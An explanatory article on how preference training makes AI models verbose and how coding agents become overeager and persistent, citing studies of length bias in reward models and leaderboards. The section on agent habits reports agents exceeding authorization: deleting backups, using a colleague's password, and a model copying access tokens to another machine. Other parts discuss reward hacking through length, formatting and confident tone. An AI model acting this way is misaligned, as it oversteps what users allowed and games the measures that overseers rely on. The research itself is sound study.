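# How reinforcement learning from human feedback makes AI models verbose, persistent and over-eager

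## What is RLHF, and which habits is it blamed for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to score well with that second model. The method suits tasks such as giving a helpful answer, where nobody can write a formula for success. In chess, by contrast, a programmer can simply reward the program for winning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it from early work on control problems, through summarization and question answering, to general chat models such as ChatGPT.

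Users and researchers also blame RLHF for irritating habits. Chatbots write five paragraphs where one would do. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and a command line, make changes nobody requested, guess when they could have asked a short question, and re-run checks that have already passed. Whether RLHF causes these habits depends on what the training rewards.

### The pipeline

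A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper's method is still the standard way to explain RLHF.

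RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors produced preference data by ranking four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each labeled with the response the contractor preferred. These labels are noisy, because two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time and OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons to save money.

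The pairs serve to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The usual link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two responses to it, and r is the reward. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The labels don't record why people made those choices, though. If raters often pick the longer answer because it has more content, length will predict the label about as well as content does, and the reward model may learn to reward either.

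The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, generates responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The training objective has two parts:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) )

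E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and the positive number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

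The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

π* is the best possible policy, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. In words: take each response's original probability and multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Because of that exponential, a slight but consistent preference in the ratings can become a strong one in the model's behavior. Suppose the reference policy gives two replies equally often, and the reward model scores the wordier one 0.1 points higher. Under Bradley–Terry, this gap means raters choose the wordier reply only 52.5% of the time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) set β to 0.02 for a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. At that value, the optimal policy gives the wordier reply e^5 times as often as the other, or about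 148 times. Real training does not get that far, and Nakano and colleagues stopped theirs early, partly to limit drift from the reference policy.

The format of InstructGPT's training also matters for agents. Each episode consisted of a prompt, one response and a score, so the model could not get an answer to a question or damage any files. The contractors had instructions to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

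### What else goes into a current model

Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods. Four of them often come up in arguments about these habits.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of preference pairs but no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

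r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The resulting formula expresses the probability that a person prefers one response to the other in terms of the policy and the reference model, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs.

Training on AI feedback keeps the RLHF pipeline but replaces the human raters with a language model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces preferences with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. The algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO) can replace PPO. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others. Developers often pair it with RLVR, but it works with any source of reward.

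Current models go through a mixture of such stages. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for instance, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together. A habit in the finished model therefore doesn't show which stage produced it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human feedback, AI feedback and automatic checks as versions of one problem. Each is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and the model learns whatever the stand-in rewards. The paper lists verbosity as a typical result when the stand-in is a human or AI preference, and shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning when it is a check on the final answer.

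### The habits, on a one-line bug

Suppose a shop's software has a function that adds up the month's sales but stops one day early because of an error in its loop. The owner tells a coding agent that the monthly total leaves out the last day and asks it to fix this. The fix is a single "+ 1", and the project already has a test for the function that runs in two seconds. An agent with good judgment changes the line, runs the test, and reports in a sentence or two what was wrong and that the test now passes.

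Verbosity is output longer than the request needs. In this example, the repair is fine, but the report is six hundred words long and includes an explanation of how loops count and a list of other functions the owner might like to review.

Verbosity is the oldest of these complaints. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one of the first large applications of RLHF to language, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that their bigger model's summaries of news articles averaged 127 characters after supervised training and 175 after reinforcement learning. The longer summaries were not necessarily verbose, since raters found that they covered more of the original. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) list WebGPT among the other early systems whose answers grew longer. WebGPT's rating guidelines may have contributed, since they ranked adding helpful information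 above avoiding irrelevant information.

Acting without asking means going ahead on a guess when a question would be easy to answer and a wrong guess would do harm. If the faulty line had a comment next to it saying "last day excluded, figures arrive late", the line could be either a bug or a deliberate rule. The model should then ask one short question, because the owner can answer it in seconds and a wrong guess would change the shop's accounts. Without the comment, the same question would be a nuisance.

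An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized on a task that is itself harmless. For example, an agent asked to fix a loop also upgrades a library, deletes an old backup that looks unused, and publishes the result to the shared copy of the code. Over-editing is a milder, related habit of changing more code than the fix needs. The agent rewrites the whole function in a style it produces more often, so the owner has to read forty changed lines instead of one.

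*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise definition. An action is overeager if it falls outside what the prompt explicitly or implicitly authorizes, and either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had marked as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. The researchers classify overeagerness as an authorization problem because an agent can complete the task perfectly and still do damage. In their example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some live passwords. The cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest.

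An agent may also be authorized to do less than it assumes. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) includes the case of an agent that treats a diagnostic question as an instruction. If the shop owner had only asked why the total leaves out the last day, the agent should have explained the reason and left the code alone.

Over-verification is checking that takes more effort than the errors it is likely to catch would justify. The two-second test is worth running because off-by-one repairs easily go wrong. Running it three more times on unchanged code will catch nothing new. A forty-minute run of every test in the project is harder to judge. It is wasteful if nothing else uses the function, but sensible if the total is used in the shop's tax return.

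Persistence is an agent's tendency to keep working instead of stopping, asking or reporting failure. Users often want this, because an agent that gave up at the first error would be useless. But suppose the test needs a database, and the database rejects the agent's password. A good agent reports that it has made the fix but couldn't test it, and explains why. One that is too persistent looks for a colleague's password and uses it. Lim and Neo cite a similar real case from OpenAI, in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job. The user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Persistence can lead to overeager actions like these, or to endless checking.

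### Three claims that people run together

"RLHF makes models overeager" sounds like one claim, but it contains three, and each needs its own evidence.

The most modest claim is that models have these habits at all, and the developers' own reports offer considerable support for it. In the system card, or safety report, released with GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. According to Lim and Neo, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports "excessive proactiveness" in its Kimi K3.

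The claim that training causes these habits needs its own evidence. The best evidence would compare the same model before and after a stage of training, as Stiennon and colleagues could do for the length of summaries. In agents, the habits could also come from the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and permissions. Qu and colleagues ran the same models in several commercial and open-source harnesses and found that the rate of overeager actions depended heavily on the harness. Because the models were the same, their training cannot explain the differences between harnesses.

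The strongest claim, that human preferences are the part of training responsible, needs qualifying even for length. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), summaries averaged 132 characters after supervised training, 161 after reinforcement learning on human labels, and 164 after reinforcement learning on AI labels. So human raters are not necessary for the effect, though an AI rater may well have learned to prefer longer summaries from human writing and human ratings.

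Human feedback also doesn't always teach a model what the raters themselves like. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that this instruction was partly responsible.

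Excessive persistence may come from a different part of training than human feedback. Moonshot guesses that Kimi K3 became too persistent because it was trained on long tasks, where an agent has to work through many steps to reach a result. This is a developer's conjecture about one model, and far weaker evidence than the measurements of response length.

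## Why does training on human preferences make answers longer?

Answers get longer because training amplifies a mild preference in the ratings. Raters pick the longer of two answers a little more often. The reward model learns from these ratings to score answers largely by length, so adding sentences is an easy way to score higher during reinforcement learning.

### How a slight lean becomes a strong habit

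Singhal and colleagues tested how often the longer answer was the preferred one in three public sets of preference data. Always choosing the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT's comparisons, 59.6% on technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, suggest that complex answers are hard to judge, so raters take length as a sign of thoroughness. That explanation fits WebGPT, where people compared the answers directly, better than it fits the other datasets. The Stack Exchange labels come from upvotes, and the RLCD labels involve no rater. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, following a hidden instruction to make one of them worse. The better answer presumably tends to be longer there because models write more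 when they are trying to be helpful.

The reward model has to predict these labels, and on WebGPT it does this poorly. It picks the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time, so length could account for much of the little it has learned. Singhal and colleagues tested this by sampling eight answers to each prompt and correlating their scores with their lengths. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half of the variation in scores.

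The researchers also tracked how the reward model scored each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, it scored the two answers about equally. When it was confident, it nearly always favored the longer answer, including in most of the cases where it was wrong. They think a small number of easy pairs teach the model to rely on length, while the rest of the data teaches it very little.

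Optimization does the rest. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher because it is longer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would pick the longer answer 55% of the time, which is about what the WebGPT data show. The exact solution of the training objective gives the trained policy's odds:

π*(long) / π*(short) = [ π_ref(long) / π_ref(short) ] · e^(Δr / β)

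Here Δr is the reward gap. If the policy starts out giving each answer 50% of the time and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the longer answer become e^2, or about 7.4 to 1, so the policy gives it 88% of the time. At β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, it does so 99% of the time. The policy would match the raters' 55% only at β = 1.

Developers have a good reason to set β well below 1. Raters may pick a correct answer over a wrong one only 70% of the time, but developers want the model to be right more often than that. With a low β, training turns the raters' noisy majority preference into a near-certain choice by the model, which is much of why RLHF is useful. It does the same when most raters preferred an answer only because it was longer.

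The same thing happens across a range of lengths. Suppose the lengths of the original answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by a for every extra token (a word or fragment of a word). The optimal policy's mean length then rises by a·s²/β. With a standard deviation of 30 tokens, a reward that rises by 0.2 for every 50 tokens, and β = 0.1, answers grow by 36 tokens on average, even if the extra words add nothing.

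### The founding experiments

Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, but mostly treated this as a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues studied it directly. They started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. For each of the three datasets, they then trained a reward model and ran PPO.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
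|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | human raters | upvotes | language model |
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

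On WebGPT, the average answer more than doubled in length, and it might have grown further if the researchers hadn't cut every answer off at 256 tokens. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model gave a single sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a paragraph that covered safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that the behavior was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

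To see how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens each and compared scores before and after training within each group. If PPO had taught the model to write better answers, scores should have risen at equal length too. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. That figure is uncertain because few of the trained answers were as short as the original ones. In a second run, a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%. On Stack Exchange it was about half, although the answers there were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

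The next experiment removed the learned reward model altogether. The replacement knew nothing about an answer except its length:

R(y) = 1 − | len(y) / L − 1 |

The length-only reward is highest when an answer hits a target length L, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's language models, compared the trained policies' answers with the starting model's. By this measure, training on length alone worked about as well as training on a reward model learned from thousands of comparisons. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time and the learned-reward policy won 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%.

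The simulated raters were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, when the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so PPO had changed something besides the word count. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out filler such as repetition, because the starting model would rarely have written it, and so the policy has to reach the target length by describing more.

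They also tried to stop answers from growing longer. By the formula above, tripling β from 0.04 to 0.12 should cut the growth to about a third. On WebGPT the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it didn't fall at all, so real training does not simply settle at the theoretical optimum. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked only on RLCD. On the other two datasets, the reward stopped rising during training. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT by their recent average and spread gave the most encouraging result. Answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the simulated raters liked them about as much. Under all these changes to PPO, though, answers still ended up longer than the starting model's.

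Changing the preference data had stronger and less predictable effects. The researchers balanced the data by discarding pairs until the longer answer won half the time at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation between score and length stayed at 0.62 even with balanced data, so an uneven number of long and short winners can't be the whole explanation.

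With balancing, the answers on Stack Exchange averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the simulated raters preferred them to the standard PPO answers 57% of the time. However, the standard answers were running into the 256-token limit, so some may have lost because they were cut off.

A gentler change was to add pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to an unrelated question. This roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT, to 0.35, without reducing accuracy, and shortened the answers to 139 tokens.

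Two side experiments indicate that answers get longer when the ratings reward length. DPO also lengthened the WebGPT answers, from 100 tokens to 164, so the growth is not specific to PPO. When the researchers trained a reward model on ratings of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell slightly as answers got longer, and training against it with PPO did not lengthen answers. Short answers can score well on harmlessness because a refusal is short and usually harmless.

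The study is limited because its policies were small even for 2023 and only one of its datasets contains direct human comparisons. The simulated raters may also have had their own length bias, despite the check described above. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the smaller ones, but that is weak evidence about the far larger models in use today.

### Is the extra length padding?

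But longer answers often contain more information, and it can be hard to separate the added information from the added length. In another example from Singhal and colleagues, the original model was asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, and it chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, but it also added seven sentences of padding about glass, cups, salt and sand.

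*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) treats a preference for a longer answer as fine if its content is better, and as a sign of length bias if its content is the same or worse. But content and length are correlated in ordinary preference data, so the data alone can't show which one a rater or a reward model responded to.

The comparison at equal length doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that PPO earned most of its extra reward on WebGPT by moving to longer answers, but if those answers contained more facts, the benefit of the facts would also have shown up as an effect of length. The result does undermine the idea that PPO taught the model to write better answers of a given length, for instance by making them more accurate or relevant. PPO may have done some of that on Stack Exchange, but there is little sign of it on WebGPT.

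Other evidence suggests that part of the preference for length is legitimate. Some requests, such as one for a full explanation of a mortgage contract, need a long answer. The length-only policy's answers beat longer answers picked from the starting model, which is hard to explain if the extra words added nothing. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Bu and colleagues found in 2025 that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward, including balancing the data, also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favor the longer answer, the methods more than doubled the failure rate.

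To isolate the effect of padding, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add words without adding content. In one example, a short sentence listing the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "muscular fortification through resistance training". The reward models and LLM judges they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

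Bharadwaj and colleagues made similar pairs for four other surface features: lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. When little else changed, people slightly preferred responses without the features (an average correlation of −0.12 across all five), while a strong reward model clearly favoured responses with them (+0.36). The human figure rests on only 100 pairs per feature, but the result supports the view that reward models exaggerate patterns in the data.

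A reward model that ignored length completely would make mistakes on questions that need detail. The problem is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing useful.

### Do current reward models still favor length?

Some reward models are biased toward long answers, and some are now biased toward short ones. The best evidence for this change is in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested an older reward model, based on DeBERTa and released in 2023, and four recent ones that score near the top of public rankings. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data partly to remove the preference for long answers.

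The researchers collected a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct one of about 171 for each grade-school math problem in a set. They then had a small language model rewrite the correct answer in about 477 words on average. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the longer version.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers verbose correct answer to wrong one | Score–length correlation, all prompts pooled | Score–length correlation, same prompt |
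|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

DeBERTa could not tell right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it looked highly accurate when the right answer was longer, because it was rewarding length. The four newer models scored 7 to 25 percentage points lower when the correct answer was verbose, because they penalized length enough to choose a shorter wrong answer.

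This result supports only limited conclusions. The test never asked the models to choose between a concise correct answer and a verbose correct one. It is also reasonable to mark down a bloated solution to a simple sum, though not so much that a wrong answer scores higher. The rewriting may also have introduced errors.

The correlations in the table show that the newer reward models don't simply score longer answers lower. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, all five gave higher scores to longer answers overall. But that figure mixes answers to different prompts, and it would be positive if the prompts that call for long answers also happened to get good ones. Training a policy depends on how the reward model ranks different answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of several hundred everyday requests, the correlations between length and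 score for the newer models lay between −0.06 and 0.13. Singhal and colleagues had found much higher correlations, from 0.55 to 0.72, but they used their own prompts and models, so the comparison is rough.

*PIKA* (2025) also found a modest effect when it used a reward model to choose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

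Other recent tests are much less reassuring. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which a person had voted for the shorter one, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models scored the shorter answer higher only 33% of the time on average, with a range of 20% to 51%. One of the lowest results, 23%, came from a model in the same Skywork series that penalized verbose math answers.

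These pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard. Some voters may have chosen badly, in which case even a perfect model of majority preference would not match their choices. Still, a reward model unaffected by length or formatting should not score so far below 50%. The contrast with the math results suggests that curation can remove the bias on one kind of question but not another.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on a widely used preference dataset from 2024. They tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect answers. The model chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, and 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style. When the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4%, which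 is worse than guessing.

Reward models also score each step in a chain of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found that such models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues.

Training against a biased reward model still makes current language models wordier. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO against an unmodified reward model, and its average answer grew from 274 words to 331. A separate AI judge rated unnecessary verbosity at 0.53 before training and 0.74 after, while quality barely changed, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's average answer grew less, from 301 words to 318. The experiment tested a bad case, because its reward model scored lowest of the five on the 1,000 pairs.

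A developer who chooses a reward model carefully can therefore avoid most of the effect that Singhal and colleagues measured, at least on some kinds of task. These experiments cover only public reward models, so nobody outside the large AI companies can say how far those companies have avoided it.

### Lists, bold text and a confident tone

Length is one of several surface features that preference training can reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. When answers were rewritten so that only one version had a list, models preferred that version 89.5% of the time.

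The people who judged the rewritten pairs liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so a model that uses many bullet points may be giving raters what they want. Jargon is a clearer case of reward model error, because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs.

According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", can also raise a response's score. These features often appear in longer responses, but *BA-DPO* (2026) cites evidence that correcting for length alone doesn't remove reward models' preference for certain formats.

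Tone also affects the scores reward models give. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers but not wrong ones, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the one that expressed no doubt. On math questions, the four newer models chose the hedged wrong answer less than 6% of the time. InstructGPT hedged too much, but training against these newer reward models would push a policy towards sounding certain whether or not it is right.

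## How can a thorough answer be told from a padded one?

A legal opinion may need more than two thousand words, while twenty are too many to name the capital of France, so a word count alone can't show whether an answer is padded. Every measure of padding therefore compares the answer with something else, and the measures differ mainly in what that is.

### The shortest sufficient answer

The simplest method is to ask questions with very short correct answers and count the extra text in each reply. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) does this with YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts. Sixty contain almost no information, such as "42", "help" or a row of emoji, and a good reply asks what the user wants or briefly acknowledges the message. Another 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*. The other 118 ask for one line of code, such as the command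 that counts the lines in a file.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear. They cut each answer until any further cut would have spoiled it, and revised or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was sufficient. For *1984*, the result is "George Orwell". A model's score on a prompt is its excess length:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

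L is the length of the model's reply in characters, and B is the length of the shortest sufficient answer. Formatting marks and hidden reasoning don't count. The overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the median excesses for the three kinds of prompt.

The researchers ran 76 models, counting some twice because they have a separate reasoning mode. The table gives the excess characters for eight of them.

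| Model | YapIndex | Unclear prompts | Single facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1427 | 1199.5 | 985.5 | 2096 |

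GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, did best, and GLM-4.5 did worst. A small excess isn't necessarily padding, though. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has an excess of 43 characters, because "Jupiter" would have been enough. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 score about 50 on factual questions, roughly what a model would score by answering in one full sentence, and few users would call that padding. Most users would apply the word to GLM-4.5's typical excess on a request for one line of code, which is about 2,100 characters, or some 350 words.

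Models also pad different kinds of answers. GPT-5 was the most concise model on factual questions but wrote far more than necessary when the prompt was unclear, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly padded its code. When the prompt was just the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the angle of rainbows.

Newer models were slightly wordier on average. For the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex is 0.21, so date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this small could easily arise by chance. Scores moved in both directions within model families. Claude Sonnet's rose from 200 in version 3.5 to 285 in version 4.5, while GLM's fell from 1,427 in version 4.5 to 66 in version 4.7. Borisov and colleagues conclude that verbosity depends on training after pretraining, not on a model's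 size or ability. That is plausible, but comparing finished models can't confirm it.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer gets a perfect score. It also leaves out every question that deserves a long answer, where thoroughness and padding are hardest to tell apart.

### An expert's answer

For harder questions, researchers can compare a model's answer with an expert's. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on legal research and includes reference answers by experts, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words. Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the experts, averaging about 350 words.

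Models that wrote more also tended to get more questions fully right, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to ability, since stronger models happen to write more. Its best evidence is GPT-5.5, which came second on accuracy with one of the shortest answers, about 990 words. The paper also found that the agents used the extra words to add section headings, work through every element of a statute, even undisputed ones, and recite background that the question didn't require. The experts stated only the holding and the controlling authorities.

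A client with no legal training might want some of that background, so 536 words, the right length for a lawyer, may not suit everyone. But the expert answers were complete and correct, so the agents did not need four times the length to get the law right.

### How evaluation rewards padding

Developers choose between models by their test scores, so a test that favors long answers encourages padding even if nobody trains on it directly. Tests that grade against a list of points can favor long answers. *MA-Bench* (2026) has models write operational planning briefs, normally with a limit of 3,000 words. The rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.26 with the limit and 0.70 without it. Longer briefs could cover more of the points on the list, so they were not necessarily padded. Under the limit, a model has to select the most important points, as a person writing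 for a busy reader would.

Grading against a list of requirements doesn't always favor longer answers. In *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), LLM judges answered yes or no to each requirement for a piece of code, and their scores didn't correlate significantly with the code's length. Making a program longer doesn't by itself meet more requirements, whereas adding a paragraph to a planning brief often can.

Judges who only pick the better of two answers are easier to sway. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) studied a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. When they told the baseline model to be detailed, its answers beat its usual ones 64.3% of the time. When they told it to be concise, its answers won 22.9% of the time, even though the instruction also asked for all the necessary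 information.

Their correction starts from a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

P(m preferred to b | x) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline and x is the instruction. The θ terms stand for each model's general quality. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the tenth hundred. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than another. After fitting the regression to the judge's past choices, the researchers set Δ to zero and recompute the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

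With this correction, the concise version's win rate rose to 41.9% and the detailed version's fell to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed twenty places in the rankings. The models that fell furthest were open ones trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that such models had exploited the test's length bias.

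The regression may also remove credit for useful detail. Borisov and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hu and colleagues, who argue that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. The regression includes length but not information, so it can't separate their effects. The correction did raise the ranking's rank correlation with human users' votes from 0.94 to 0.98. But people also favor long answers, so this shows only that the correction brought the judge closer to biased human voters.

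The correction also created a new way to cheat. If a developer cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a much higher win rate at equal length. This raised one model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

The same idea works for human voters. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, added style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

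P(A beats B) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + γ · z )

z is the difference in length divided by the two answers' combined length, then put on a standard scale. LMSYS included similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. That is a mild preference, much like those in the training data, but it was enough to reorder the rankings. Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th to 18th after the correction for all four features, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

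LMSYS cautions that these data are observational. A reply that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better, and the regression will then treat part of its quality as style.

### What leaderboards do in 2026

The site, now called Arena, has kept this approach and extended it. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that the public data lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026. Arena's staff added it, so the company was evidently still maintaining a style-controlled text ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in the same month it added two more terms to the regression, to correct for a bias in some of its newer votes toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

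In August 2025, though, Arena turned style control off by default for its ranking of search tools, because style affected those votes differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for how long an answer takes to load, as well as for length and formatting.

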